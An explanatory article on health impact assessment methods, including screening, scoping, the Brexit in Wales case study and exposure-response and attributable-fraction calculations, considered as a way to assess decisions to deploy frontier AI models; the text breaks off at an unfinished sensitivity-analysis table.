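# Applying health impact assessment to decisions about deploying frontier AI

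## What are health impact assessment and a frontier AI deployment decision?

Health impact assessment (HIA) is a structured process for estimating a proposal's likely health effects and who will bear them, and for recommending changes to the proposal. The proposal usually comes from outside the health sector, such as a road, a housing scheme, a zoning code or a minimum wage. Health departments, universities, consultants and community groups carry out the assessments and give the results to whoever can approve, amend or drop the proposal. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, make comparable decisions whenever they release a model to the public. Many of these decisions may affect health, even though few are about health.

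### Definitions

The most widely cited definition of health impact assessment (HIA) dates from December 1999, after a meeting in Gothenburg, Sweden. In *Health Impact Assessment* (1999), known to practitioners as the Gothenburg consensus paper, the World Health Organization (WHO) Regional Office for Europe described HIA as a "combination of procedures, methods and tools" for judging how a policy, programme or project may affect a population's health, and how those effects are distributed within the population. For example, a bypass may reduce the average resident's exposure to exhaust but move traffic next to one poor estate. An assessor who follows the definition has to report the effect on the estate as well as the average effect.

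The US National Research Council, in *Improving Health in the United States* (2011), kept both of those elements and added others. Its committee defined HIA as a systematic process that uses many data sources and analytic methods, considers stakeholders' input, and ends in recommendations on monitoring and managing the effects. The committee also wanted the work finished before the decision so that the findings could shape the proposal. The Gothenburg paper also favors early assessment, but it allows the process to start from an intention to continue an existing policy and treats retrospective studies as useful. A review of an AI model already in use would therefore fit the Gothenburg paper better than the American definition.

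Both definitions rest on the idea of determinants of health: the social, economic, environmental and behavioural conditions that shape health, such as income, housing, air quality and social contact. enHealth's *Health Impact Assessment Guidelines* (2025), which is Australian government guidance, suggests thinking of them as the setting of a person's life, including home, transport, work and neighbourhood. For example, a new main road past a row of houses would bring traffic fumes and noise. Parents might stop letting their children walk to school, so the children would get less exercise, and an elderly resident who could no longer cross to the shops might see fewer people. The road may also raise some household incomes by making the drive to better-paid work quicker, and higher income tends to be good for health. Each of these is a causal pathway, a chain of steps by which a decision changes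 a determinant and then a health outcome. WHO's *Health impact assessment (HIA) methods* points out that an early assessment lets planners include cycle lanes and noise or speed reduction from the start.

The National Research Council gives a similar national example, the US Interstate Highway Act of 1956, which favoured road-building and the private car. The committee associated that emphasis with more driving, less physical activity, more obesity, dirtier air, and road injuries and deaths. It cited a partial estimate that health costs wholly or partly associated with transport were as high as $400 billion a year, though this does not measure the harm done by the Act. The committee conceded that nobody can know how much an assessment would have saved.

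### The usual steps

Guides divide the process into anything from four to nine steps, with little difference in substance. The National Research Council settled on six:

1. Screening: the team decides whether the proposal needs an assessment and whether the results could be of use.
2. Scoping: the team sets the effects, populations, period and methods that the assessment will cover.
3. Assessment: the team describes the present health of the people affected, then estimates how the proposal and its alternatives would change it.
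4. Recommendations: the team proposes changes to the design, or measures to manage the effects it expects.
5. Reporting: the team presents its findings and recommendations to the decision-maker, the public and other interested parties.
6. Monitoring and evaluation: someone tracks what the decision-maker did with the recommendations, and sometimes what happened to people's health.

The decision stays with the decision-maker, who has to weigh health against cost, feasibility and politics. In the United States, most assessment teams work outside the formal decision process and have no authority over the proposal. Their training varies, but according to the National Research Council, a typical American practitioner had a master's degree in public health or an equivalent and had attended a course of two to five days.

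The Gothenburg paper also named four values that should govern the work: democracy, equity, sustainable development (attention to long-term and indirect effects), and the ethical use of evidence. Democracy and equity explain why an HIA so often includes a public workshop as well as a literature review. Assessments often fall short on democracy, however. The National Research Council found that many involve the affected public barely or not at all, because they lack time or money or because the sponsor expects participation to cause delays.

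### How long an assessment takes

Practitioners classify HIAs by the effort they require. A rapid HIA relies mainly on published research and qualitative judgement, and is often called a desktop HIA if it has little or no public involvement. An intermediate HIA follows more complex pathways and involves more stakeholders, but collects little new data. A comprehensive HIA covers a wider range of effects and usually collects new data. The durations below come from Public Health Wales (2026), the National Research Council, and *Conducting an HIA*, Community Commons' web guide for American practitioners.

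| Guidance | Desktop | Rapid | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Wales | A few hours or a day | A few days to a few months | Not used | Many months |
| National Research Council | A form of rapid HIA | Weeks to months | Longer than rapid, no figure | Can exceed a year |
| Community Commons | 2 to 6 weeks | Up to 3 months | Varies | Up to 6 months or more |

The labels do not correspond to fixed amounts of work. A desktop assessment takes an afternoon in Wales but may take a month in the United States, and the National Research Council noted that practitioners rarely use the categories consistently. Most assessments under new Welsh rules will be rapid ones that take days or weeks, according to Public Health Wales' *Health Impact Assessment (HIA) regulations*.

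*Health Impact Assessment (HIA) and the HIA Regulations* (Green, Williams and Chaundy, 2026) gives a Welsh example of each main type of HIA. In the rapid example, assessors centred the HIA of a proposed national lung cancer screening programme on a workshop with 20 participants, looking for unintended effects and for groups who might lose out. The comprehensive example assessed climate change in Wales as a whole.

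The Gothenburg paper, the founding document, also suggested a "health impact review" for policies, or clusters of policies, too broad to analyse in depth. Reviewers would give a summary estimate of the most significant effects without trying to trace each one to a particular part of the policy. Later guides mostly dropped this category, but it is probably the closest the paper came to a subject like general-purpose AI. Such a review draws largely on published analyses of similar policies, so it works only where somebody has already studied something comparable.

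### Origins, and how HIA differs from its neighbours

HIA emerged in the 1980s and 1990s from two older lines of work, environmental impact assessment (EIA) and "healthy public policy". EIA is the procedure authorities use to estimate a project's effects on its surroundings before they approve it. WHO's early interest in HIA came through EIA, from water-management projects that needed health added to their environmental assessments. Healthy public policy is the idea that governments should use all their policies, not only their health services, to create conditions in which people stay well. The health policy scholar Nancy Milio, quoted in a draft WHO paper, wanted policies that "make healthful choices easy and damaging choices difficult". Officials had few practical tools for writing such policies, and HIA offered one. The International Association for Impact Assessment, in *Health Impact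 Assessment*, counts the effort to reduce health inequities as a third origin.

The first American HIA conducted separately from environmental review assessed an increase in the minimum wage in San Francisco in 1999. By mid-2014, more than 300 HIAs were complete or in progress in the United States, according to *An Evaluation of Health Impact Assessments in the United States, 2011–2014* (Bourcier, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2015). Most American HIAs remain voluntary, but the Welsh Government's *Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* will require public bodies in Wales to carry out HIAs of their strategic decisions from April 2027.

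Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the practice most similar to health impact assessment (HIA). Almost every country requires EIA by law, but WHO notes that an EIA typically leaves out health or covers only physical influences, such as pollutants, in purely quantitative terms. An HIA may also consider income, housing or isolation, and can use interviews and local knowledge as evidence. The two can be combined. US environmental law already calls for an analysis of health effects, and the National Research Council recommended the HIA steps as a suitable way to do it. Health risk assessment is narrower still. *The Different Types of Health Assessments*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes it as a calculation of the risk from specific chemicals or other hazards. An HIA team may use such a calculation as one input.

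Health technology assessment has a similar name but a different purpose. An agency evaluates how well a drug, test, device or vaccine works and what it costs, often so that an insurer or health service can decide whether to pay for it. A hospital system considering AI software to read chest X-rays would want this kind of assessment. A chatbot that people use for homework, coding and company may affect their health, but it is not a health technology in the ordinary sense.

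In a clinical trial, researchers typically assign people at random to receive a treatment or not, then compare the results. This produces new evidence about one treatment in the people who enrolled. An HIA forecasts how a proposal will affect a whole population before it takes effect, usually using evidence from studies of other people in other places. It has a much broader scope than a trial but is much weaker at establishing cause and effect, and its forecasts can be no more reliable than the studies they use.

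### What a developer decides at deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Most are built around large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and often images and sound, that can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. The same model may run a consumer chatbot, a bank's customer service line and a programmer's tools. A deployment decision is a developer's or regulator's choice to make such a model, or a major new feature of one, available to users. In practice it is several choices, which differ in how many people they reach and how much control the developer keeps.

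A developer's own staff often use the model first, for work such as programming and research. Few people are directly exposed at this stage, and the developer can stop at any time. Release through a programming interface lets other firms send requests to the model and build products on it. The developer can refuse a customer or switch off access, but it may know little about who the final users are or what the products tell them. In a consumer release, the developer runs the app itself, sets the age limits, default behaviour and warnings, and can see how people use the service.

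In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This complicates the last step of an HIA, which depends on someone being able to monitor what happens after the decision and act on it.

A review triggered only by new models would miss new features such as memory and voice, which can be added without changing the underlying model. Memory allows a chatbot to carry details of a person's life from one conversation to the next, and voice lets people talk to it aloud. Either could change how long people spend with the product and what they use it for. Developers can also choose a staged release, which opens a model or feature to growing groups of users with checks between stages. They commonly test models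 against their own safety frameworks before launch.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" of September 2026. If a change to the product affected the health of one user in ten thousand, that would be 120,000 people, and a pilot with a few hundred volunteers would probably miss the effect.

Assessors of a road project know its route, its neighbours and its opening date, and roughly how people will use it. A frontier model has no fixed location, and its users decide what it is for after its release. Developers also release new models several times a year, too often for a comprehensive HIA to keep up. But HIA has never been limited to construction projects. The 23 American assessments that Bourcier and colleagues studied in depth included ones on New Hampshire's state budget, California's carbon-trading rules and the introduction of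 new metering technology in Illinois. A state budget has no single purpose either, though the people who draw it up at least know which programmes they are paying for. Can a method built for roads, housing and public policy guide the release of a product whose purposes its developer cannot list?

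## How does an assessment choose what to examine?

Almost any large decision affects health, and no team can study every effect. Screening and scoping, the first two steps of an HIA, narrow the work. Both are harder for a broad proposal, which has more possible effects and fewer comparable cases to learn from.

### Screening

Suppose a council plans to withdraw a rural bus service to save money. A screening team might use Human Impact Partners' *HIA Screening Worksheet* (2017), from an American non-profit organisation, or the tool in the Institute of Public Health's *Health Impact Assessment Guidance*, which covers Ireland and Northern Ireland. Between them they cover these questions:

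- How many people would the decision affect? The bus may have only a few hundred regular passengers, but the Institute treats a small change as potentially important if it falls on a highly vulnerable population.
- How severe would the effects be, and could people recover from them? The Institute has teams consider whether each effect is permanent or temporary. Missing a few outings does little lasting harm, but missing a hospital appointment could delay a cancer diagnosis.
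- Who is most vulnerable? The Institute lists the young and old, people with low or insecure incomes, people in poor health and their carers, people who face isolation or discrimination, and people in deprived or poorly served areas. A passenger without a car may belong to several of these groups.
- Is the decision still open? The council needs time to read the findings before it votes, and has to be willing to change the plan.
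- Would an assessment add anything? It may not if the council has already considered health, or if nobody has the evidence or methods to analyse the effects.

Some checklists use scores. Teams using the UCLA Health Impact Assessment Project's *HIA Screening Checklist of Health Determinants* (2002) rate both the likelihood and the magnitude of an effect on each determinant from 1 to 3. *Deciding if a health impact assessment is required (screening for HIA)*, a 2003 bulletin from the Health Development Agency, a former English public health body, describes how officers at North Tyneside Council in England answered 16 questions about a policy and then gave its overall effects a net score from −4 to +4. Only an extreme score led to further questions. A net score can hide harm, because a plan that helped drivers but hurt bus passengers might score near zero and not be examined further.

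Other questions concern the assessment's chances of success more than anyone's health. In the *Health Impact Assessment Generic Screening Tool* (2017), a major political obstacle counts against doing an assessment. This is sensible for a small health department that can do only one assessment a year, but it also means that a decision-maker can avoid scrutiny by being hostile to the assessment.

The Institute recommends screening by two or three professionals who between them know HIA, the proposal and its setting. In Wales, a small group of stakeholders usually holds a screening workshop, according to Green and colleagues. A workshop gives more people a stake in the result, but the Institute notes that holding one for every project takes too many resources. It therefore prefers written triggers, with case-by-case screening for unusual proposals. For example, a planning authority could require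 an HIA for any housing development above a set size, and the Institute suggests thresholds ranging from 20 to 500 dwellings. The new Welsh rules have a much looser trigger, "a decision of a strategic nature", and the Welsh Government leaves each public body to judge which of its decisions qualify.

Screening can end in several ways. The team may call for further assessment, as happened with a proposed 22,000-seat stadium at Falmer, near Brighton, where screening suggested economic and educational benefits but left questions about traffic, noise and parking unanswered. The team may instead find that another procedure, such as an environmental impact assessment, would suit the proposal better. If the effects are negligible or already obvious, the process can end at screening, and the European Commission expects the team to publish that result.

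The team may also learn enough from screening to recommend changes straight away. In a pilot that the Health Development Agency describes, three social landlords each screened a project of their own, such as an estate regeneration programme. All three stopped there because they had already found plenty to improve. The Agency advises practitioners to be ready to say no to an assessment, especially where the evidence is very clear or someone has already assessed a similar proposal.

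Screening can also help a team choose among many proposals. Researchers in East London read summaries of more than 50 regeneration projects, narrowed them to ten that affected determinants of health such as housing and employment, and then chose three based on timing and capacity. They wanted test cases for a toolkit, so these three may not have had the largest health effects. Other teams skipped screening. When the Agency evaluated a set of completed HIAs, none of the people it questioned had taken part in screening for them. They attributed this to the lack of agreed tools and of any legal obligation.

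### Scoping

Scoping usually starts with the causal pathways, which a team can draw as a diagram of boxes and arrows running from the decision to a health outcome. Part of the diagram for the bus service might read:

- service withdrawn → fewer trips by people without cars → missed medical appointments → later diagnosis → more serious illness
- service withdrawn → fewer visits to friends and family → isolation → depression
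- service withdrawn → more car journeys → more exhaust fumes → more heart and lung disease

The Institute of Public Health recommends a "source-pathway-receptor" model. The source is the part of the proposal that starts the change, the receptor is the population that experiences it, and the pathway connects the two. The team briefly checks the research to see whether the pathway is plausible, then judges whether it is probable in this place. Long chains need care, because if each of three links independently has an even chance of holding, the whole chain has one chance in eight. The team also checks whether the proposer has formally committed to anything that would break the chain. If the council had already funded a minibus to the hospital, the team could drop missed appointments from the scope and record why.

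Next, the team decides what area and period to examine. The Institute's template has a row for each determinant, with columns for the stage of the proposal, the study area, the general population, vulnerable groups and health outcomes. For the bus service, the study area includes the villages along the route and may need to extend to the whole county, because stranded passengers may turn to a volunteer driver scheme that serves all of it. The Institute advises teams to consider everyone who shares an affected resource. The period matters too, since villagers might manage on lifts from neighbours for a month but not for a year.

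The Institute suggests starting with broad population groups, such as older people, and then picking out the relevant characteristics within them. Otherwise every characteristic becomes a separate group and the list gets too long to manage. A team can include a group without detailed data if it has good reason to think members are present and can reasonably judge how the proposal may affect them.

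The team also has to describe the baseline, which is people's present health and circumstances, and the counterfactual, which is what would happen without the proposal. The two differ if, for example, the bus company was going to close the route in two years anyway. The council's decision then only brings the harm forward by two years, and a team that assumed the route would otherwise stay open indefinitely would overstate the effect. Describing the baseline can take a lot of work, so the Institute recommends including only the data that the analysis will use.

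The team ranks the pathways and keeps those whose effects are both likely and potentially significant. Under the Institute's guidance, an effect may be significant because it is important, based on research, the baseline and local health priorities. It may also be significant because it is unacceptable or highly desirable, based on consultation responses, regulatory standards and policy. Strong public objections can therefore keep an effect in scope even if it would rank low on the research alone.

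The last task is to choose methods. On Human Impact Partners' *HIA Scoping Worksheet* (2018), the team writes questions about existing conditions and the proposal's impact, then adds indicators, data sources, methods and a priority for each. For the bus service, it might ask how many residents have no car, which it can look up in a census, and how many appointments they would miss, which may take interviews. The Institute reserves calculation mainly for pathways with a robust exposure-response function, a formula from epidemiology that gives the change in disease or death for a given change in exposure. Such functions exist for exhaust fumes, but loneliness caused by losing a bus service is harder to calculate, so the team would probably rely on interviews and earlier studies.

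The scope can change later. Public Health Wales' *Health impact assessment process* advises teams to keep it under review as new information emerges. *What makes health impact assessments successful?* (Haigh, Harris and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 55 HIAs from Australia and New Zealand and found that some teams changed scope partway through. For example, when a decision came earlier than expected, a team could instead examine how the authorities would carry out the decision.

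### A worked example: Brexit in Wales

In 2018 Public Health Wales carried out a health impact assessment of the United Kingdom's departure from the European Union. Nobody knew what form Brexit would take, and there was no comparable event to learn from. *The Public Health Implications of Brexit in Wales* (Green, Edmonds and colleagues, 2019) sets out the findings, and *Process, Practice and Progress* (Green, Ashton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team worked.

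The team had six months, from July to December 2018. A working group wrote a screening paper on the determinants, vulnerable groups and policy areas that Brexit might affect. It drafted the scoping paper at the same time to save time, which suggests that nobody expected screening to end the process. An advisory group, with members from government, universities and public health, then set priorities. Its criteria included whether there was evidence of a direct effect on health in Wales and how strong the effect might be. The priority determinants it chose were health care, research, health protection, food and mental well-being, and the priority groups included young people, adults of working age and EU nationals from outside the UK.

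While drawing the pathways, the team realised that Brexit would affect people's health only through particular changes in policy. The team listed 12 direct mechanisms, including the end of free movement, new trade agreements and the loss of EU funding. It added four indirect ones: economic decline, uncertainty about the future, more hate crime and greater political engagement. In one pathway, the end of free movement would make it harder to recruit EU staff, leading to shortages in health and social care, where many non-UK nationals work.

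For evidence, the team used research published since January 2017, Welsh health statistics, a workshop, and 17 interviews with 25 people from 12 organisations. The people who had gathered this material then met for four half-day sessions and graded each effect. "Confirmed" meant strong direct evidence that the effect had happened or would happen. "Probable" meant more likely than not, with direct evidence from limited sources, and "possible" meant plausible but with little support. They also graded intensity as major, moderate or minimal, and duration from under a year to more than ten years. Some of the results were:

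| Effect | How Brexit might cause it | Likelihood | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of health care staff | End of free movement, doubts over recognition of qualifications | Confirmed | Major |
| Less access to medicines, devices and trials | Disrupted supply chains, exclusion from EU trials | Probable | Major |
| Less affordable food | Inflation, slower economic growth | Probable | Major |
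| Disrupted food supply | Customs and tariff changes, shortage of farm workers | Possible | Major |
| More UK nationals trained for health care (a benefit) | Pressure to replace EU staff | Possible | Moderate |

Although these grades are easy to read, they are hard to check, because "major" meant noteworthy, with no number of cases attached. The likelihood grades also combined the chance of an effect with the quality of the evidence, so an effect that was very likely but little studied had no proper grade. The team found potential harm to every population group it considered, and it graded most of these harms as probable and most as major. This gave a minister little help in deciding whom to protect first.

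The grades were more informative where the team separated groups or periods. For example, losing access to European rare disease networks would have a minimal effect on the whole population but a major one on people with rare diseases. Farmers would probably suffer major harm in the short to medium term as EU payments ended, then probably gain a major long-term benefit from new markets and freedom from EU farm policy.

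The largest omission was a separate assessment of a "soft", "hard" and no-deal Brexit, which the team deliberately left out because it had little time and the negotiations kept changing. It assessed departure from the existing EU framework in general terms, so its counterfactual was in effect continued membership. But some of the grades depended heavily on the scenario. The team noted in its original summary that harm to the food supply would be probable under no deal. Later in 2019, Public Health Wales raised that grade from possible to probable because a no-deal exit had become more likely, according to *Chance of negative food standards impact from Brexit rises* (Food Safety News, 2019). A separate column for each scenario would have shown this dependence from the start.

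The team also left out smaller effects and excluded editorials by single authors. It named port and coastal towns as places that Brexit might affect, but had too little evidence to grade the effects. For mental well-being, one of its priorities, it found research on past economic downturns but no published health data on Brexit itself.

### How scoping goes wrong

When a policy is broad, assessors may be tempted to include everything. An appendix to *Process, Practice and Progress* has the Brexit team's list of priority determinants. Its 36 rows range from the licensing of medicines to gross domestic product, and all are marked "Yes" for potential impact on health. Careers advice is included, although the direction of its effect is marked "unclear". The advisory group may already have dropped other determinants, and it did emphasise a few, but 36 unranked priorities are a lot for a six-month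 project. When Public Health Wales updated the assessment, waste management and the governance of the health service came up as new impacts, even though waste was already on the list, in a row with noise, air quality and community safety.

A scope can also be too narrow. The Institute of Public Health cites 2017 draft guidelines from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, which supported a focus on environmentally related health issues in environmental assessments. A team that applied this strictly to a new road would study fumes and noise but miss the elderly resident who can no longer cross to the shops. Irish government guidelines in 2018 took a wider view of health. But a team short of time will still tend to keep the pathways it can measure, which are usually physical, and leave out effects that occur through income or isolation. Those effects are the main reason to do an HIA instead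 of a health risk assessment.

The Institute starts with a broad list of issues and cuts it quickly. Its checklist for policies and plans has 14 issues under six determinants, while the one for individual projects has about 90. The team marks each issue as relevant or not, drops whole determinants where it can, and gives a short reason, so that anyone who disagrees can see what it left out and why.

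### Involving the people affected

People who live with a decision often know of pathways that professionals miss. The council has passenger counts for its bus service, but only the passengers may know that half the village uses the Tuesday bus to collect prescriptions. If the team first hears this at the assessment stage, it may not have time to study the effect. Scoping also raises a question of fairness, because it determines whose harms the team will look for.

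Haigh and colleagues found some support for this in 11 detailed case studies. In one, community members changed the decision-makers' minds about the best location for a health service, against standard practice. In New Zealand, a community leader praised an HIA team for coming to the marae, a Māori meeting ground, and working in a culturally appropriate way. But the researchers classed community involvement as something that can make an HIA more effective, rather than as an essential. Their evidence also came largely from interviews with about three participants per case, who may have overestimated the difference they made.

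Participation takes time, and much of the work comes after the meeting. The Health Development Agency suggests a half-day workshop for screening, and notes that the people involved often give their time for free. For an HIA of a proposed electricity cable in north Wales, the team transcribed all its workshop notes, translated them into Welsh and sent them to the participants for their agreement. The steering group met separately to plan the workshop, discuss the findings and discuss the report.

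The Brexit team invited 35 people to its workshop, but only 14 came, from fields such as public health, housing and sustainable development. The workshop took place in October 2018, the fourth month of the assessment, as part of gathering evidence. Participants had little power to change the scope, because the team treated what they said as context unless strong published evidence supported it.

The Welsh lung cancer screening assessment took a less demanding approach. According to Green and colleagues, it began with the workshop of 20 people, whose findings informed five focus groups, which included veterans and people with learning disabilities, and a survey that drew 2,476 responses. Most of those people gave their views after the scope had been set. The Welsh Government recommends involving stakeholders where it is "appropriate and proportionate", but the new Welsh regulations allow a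 public body to set the scope of an HIA without consulting anyone outside it.

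## How are health effects turned into numbers?

After scoping, an assessment team has to estimate how large an effect each pathway on its list would have. It can calculate some of these effects with formulas from epidemiology, but it has to make a graded judgement about the others, as the Brexit team did.

### From exposure to deaths

The usual calculation is a comparative risk assessment, which compares people's health at their present exposure with their health at the exposure the proposal would produce. Mueller, Anderle and colleagues (2023), in *Model Choice for Quantitative Health Impact Assessment and Modelling*, set out the steps. In essence, a team needs four things:

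- the change in exposure, such as how much more pollution people would breathe
- an exposure-response function, which gives the change in risk for that change in exposure
- the baseline rate, meaning how often people already die or fall ill
- the number of people affected.

Take fine particles, the specks of soot, dust and chemical droplets less than 2.5 micrometres across. Epidemiologists usually describe their effect on deaths with a log-linear function, in which each extra microgram per cubic metre of air multiplies the death rate by the same factor. The extra deaths from a rise in pollution are then:

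extra deaths = baseline deaths × (1 − exp(−β × change in exposure))

Baseline deaths are the baseline rate times the population, and exp is the exponential function. The coefficient β (beta) comes from studies that compare death rates at different levels of pollution.

Suppose a city of one million people has 10,000 deaths a year, and a proposal would raise fine particles by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a program called COBRA for this kind of problem. According to EPA's *User’s Manual for the Co-Benefits Risk Assessment Health Impacts Screening and Mapping* (2025), it uses a low β of 0.00639 and a high β of 0.01133, from two different studies. For the city, they give:

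- low: 10,000 × (1 − exp(−0.000639)) = 6.4 extra deaths a year
- high: 10,000 × (1 − exp(−0.001133)) = 11.3 extra deaths a year

The team has to calculate the extra deaths because nobody could detect them in the city's records. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 10,000 deaths up or down by about 100, which is far more than 6 or 11.

The formula is for a death count that already includes the effect of the extra pollution. If the 10,000 deaths were counted before the rise, the team should multiply them by exp(β × change) − 1 instead, although for such a small rise the results differ by less than 0.02 deaths. Age matters more, because the low coefficient comes from a study of people aged 65 and over, and the high one from a study of adults of all ages. If 7,500 of the city's deaths were in that older age group, the low estimate would fall from 6.4 to 4.8.

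Many studies report a relative risk instead of a β. A relative risk is the risk at a higher exposure divided by the risk at a lower one. A team can convert it to β by taking its natural logarithm and dividing by the difference in exposure. For example, COMEAP, the committee that advises the UK government on air pollution and health, recommended a relative risk of death of 1.06 for every 10 micrograms. That makes β about 0.0058 and the number of extra deaths in the city 5.8.

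The same method works for illness. COBRA's coefficient for new cases of asthma in children is about 0.044, so the rise of 0.1 micrograms would increase new cases by roughly 0.4%.

### When only some people are exposed

Everyone in a city breathes its air, but only some people smoke or live alone. For exposures like these, a team can use the population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of cases in a population that would not occur without the exposure:

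PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

The rural bus service example shows how this works, using invented figures. Of 1,000 older people along the route, 200 are isolated, and isolation raises the yearly risk of depression from 10% to 15%. So p is 0.2, RR is 1.5, and the PAF is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. Counting the cases directly gives the same answer. There are 80 cases a year among the 800 people who are not isolated and 30 among the 200 who are, for a total of 110. Without isolation there would be 100, so isolation accounts for 10 of the 110 cases.

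But withdrawing the bus would only change how many people are isolated. The potential impact fraction (PIF) covers partial changes:

PIF = (p − p′)(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The new term, p′, is the proportion exposed after the change. If losing the bus isolated another 100 people, p′ would be 0.3 and the PIF would be −4.5%. The minus sign means that cases rise, here from 110 to 115. If p′ is zero, the PIF equals the PAF. For an exposure with several levels, such as light, moderate and heavy drinking, the team multiplies the share of people at each level by that level's relative risk and adds up the results, once for before the change and once for after. The PIF is the percentage by which the total falls.

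The air pollution formula is the PAF for a population in which everyone is exposed. In that case p is 1, and the PAF simplifies to 1 − 1/RR. The relative risk for a rise in pollution is exp(β × change), so the PAF equals 1 − exp(−β × change).

These formulas all assume that the exposure causes the illness. If depression makes people withdraw from company, some of the isolated residents would have been depressed anyway, and a bus would not prevent their depression. The formula would still give a PAF of 9%. Any PAF for chatbot use could be wrong for the same reason, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

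Even the coefficient for fine particles, which rests on unusually strong evidence, needs to be applied carefully. COMEAP found good evidence that the particles shorten lives, but traffic and other sources emit several pollutants together, so the committee thought the coefficient probably reflects some of the harm from nitrogen dioxide and the rest of the mixture. This matters little for a plan to close a street to traffic, which removes the whole mixture, but a team assessing a filter that traps only particles would probably overstate the benefit.

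Comparative risk assessment has other weak points. Mueller and colleagues note that teams usually take their functions from studies of other populations, which may respond differently. Teams also tend to assume that the authorities carry out the policy perfectly and that its health effects occur immediately.

### Healthy years and money

A count of deaths treats a death at 30 and a death at 90 alike, and leaves out illness. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) deals with both problems. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and analysts calculate the total in two parts:

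- years lost to early death = deaths × the years each person would otherwise have lived
- years lost to illness = cases × how long each lasts × a disability weight

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If each of the 11 people who died in the city lost ten years of life, their deaths would account for 110 DALYs. If the pollution also gave 50 people a lung disease with a weight of 0.2 for ten years, that would add 100 DALYs.

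The total lets a team compare proposals that cause different illnesses, but it depends on the weights. It also does not show who loses the years, so a team that follows the Gothenburg definition has to break the total down by group.

Economists also put a price on the risk of death, using the "value of a statistical life". *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys and everyday choices, such as how much people pay for safer cars.

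A worked result in COBRA's manual values each death at roughly $14 million. At that price, the extra deaths in the city would cost between $90 million and $160 million a year. Sonja Kahlmeier explains in a presentation that a WHO tool for walking and cycling adjusts the value of a death to each country's economy. The same number of deaths will therefore usually be assigned a lower value in a poorer country, which is hard to reconcile with HIA's commitment to equity.

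### Software for health impact assessment

Most teams use software for these calculations. COBRA covers air pollution in the United States, DYNAMO-HIA covers risk factors such as smoking, alcohol and obesity, and WHO's HEAT covers walking and cycling.

| Tool | What the user enters | What the tool produces |
|---|---|---|
| COBRA | Changes in emissions, by place and type of source | Changes in fine particles and ozone, deaths, illnesses, lost work days, cost in dollars |
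| DYNAMO-HIA | How common a risk factor is with and without the policy, disease and death rates, relative risks | Cases, deaths, life expectancy and years free of disease, for each future year |
| HEAT | Amount of walking or cycling, and population data | Early deaths avoided or caused, carbon emissions, value in money |

COBRA's main advantage is speed. A user can enter a 10% cut in one state's power-plant emissions and get results for every county in the mainland United States in 5 to 15 minutes. The program multiplies the emissions by fixed coefficients that link each county's emissions to the air in every other county, then uses health functions to estimate the health effects and assigns them prices. Its developers compared this simplified method with full atmospheric models and found close agreement, with correlations of 0.94 for road vehicles and 0.92 for power plants.

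In the manual's example, a cut in emissions prevents 22 to 29 adult deaths in Alabama over 20 years, worth $310 million to $430 million. It also prevents 5.1 non-fatal heart attacks, worth $470,000, and 0.19 emergency visits for asthma, worth $160. The numbers include fractions because COBRA adds up tiny reductions in risk across many people. Deaths make up more than 99% of the combined value of these three effects, so changing the dollar value assigned to a death would change the total almost proportionally.

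EPA describes COBRA as a screening tool and recommends more sophisticated models for detailed work. Its baseline emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018, and it does not account for electricity market responses, such as one plant running more because another runs less. Groups outside EPA still use it. Clean Air Task Force's *2024 Toll from Coal Health Impacts Methodology* (2026) describes how the group used it to map deaths and illness from coal, and other researchers have used it to estimate the harm from data centres.

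The program DYNAMO-HIA simulates a population year by year as people take up or give up a habit, fall ill and die. Lhachimi, Nusselder and colleagues (2012) tested it on Sweden, which had to lift its ban on private alcohol imports in 2004. The model projected that if the average person drank one more litre of pure alcohol a year, there would be about 170 extra deaths a year, or some 4,300 over 25 years, in a country of nine million. By the last year, about 6,600 more people would have diabetes and 1,700 more would have had a stroke.

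These figures are probably too low, because the model counted only the harm to drinkers. It left out sober people injured by drunk drivers or attacked by drunk strangers. A regression based on past experience in several Nordic countries, which can pick up some of those effects, gave a slightly higher number of deaths.

Following people over time can also produce results that look like mistakes. In a second test, Lhachimi and colleagues imagined a United Kingdom in which nobody had ever smoked. After 25 years, this population had about 36,000 more women with breast cancer than the real one, because more women were alive to develop it. A comparative risk assessment that held the population constant would not have shown this increase.

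HEAT has a narrower purpose, which is to assess walking and cycling. WHO's *Health economic assessment tool (HEAT) for walking and for cycling* (2024) is the latest guide to its methods. A city planning a cycle lane can enter the amount of extra cycling it expects, and HEAT weighs the benefits of exercise against the risks from polluted air and fatal crashes. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Health Economic Assessment Tool (HEAT) for walking and cycling* (2025) notes that the health results concern early deaths, so they exclude non-fatal injuries, such as a broken leg, and the pleasure of cycling.

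Mueller and colleagues list seven families of model, including agent-based models, in which simulated people react to each other. Agent-based models can represent habits that spread from person to person, but they need detailed data and considerable skill, and a decision-maker may struggle to follow them. Comparative risk assessment is usually the realistic choice for a small team with a deadline.

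### Carrying uncertainty through

A single figure such as "11 deaths" looks more certain than it is. The simplest remedy is to report a range. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for example, gives each COBRA result for data centres as a midpoint with the low and high figures beside it. COBRA's low and high estimates reflect two studies, so this range covers only one source of uncertainty. The true number could lie outside it if, for example, the emissions estimate were wrong.

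EPA does not offer confidence intervals for COBRA and suggests sensitivity analysis instead, which means changing an input to see how far the answer moves. In the imaginary city, the team might doubt its estimate of the pollution itself:

| Rise in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Extra deaths a year, low β | Extra deaths a year, high β |
|---|---|---|
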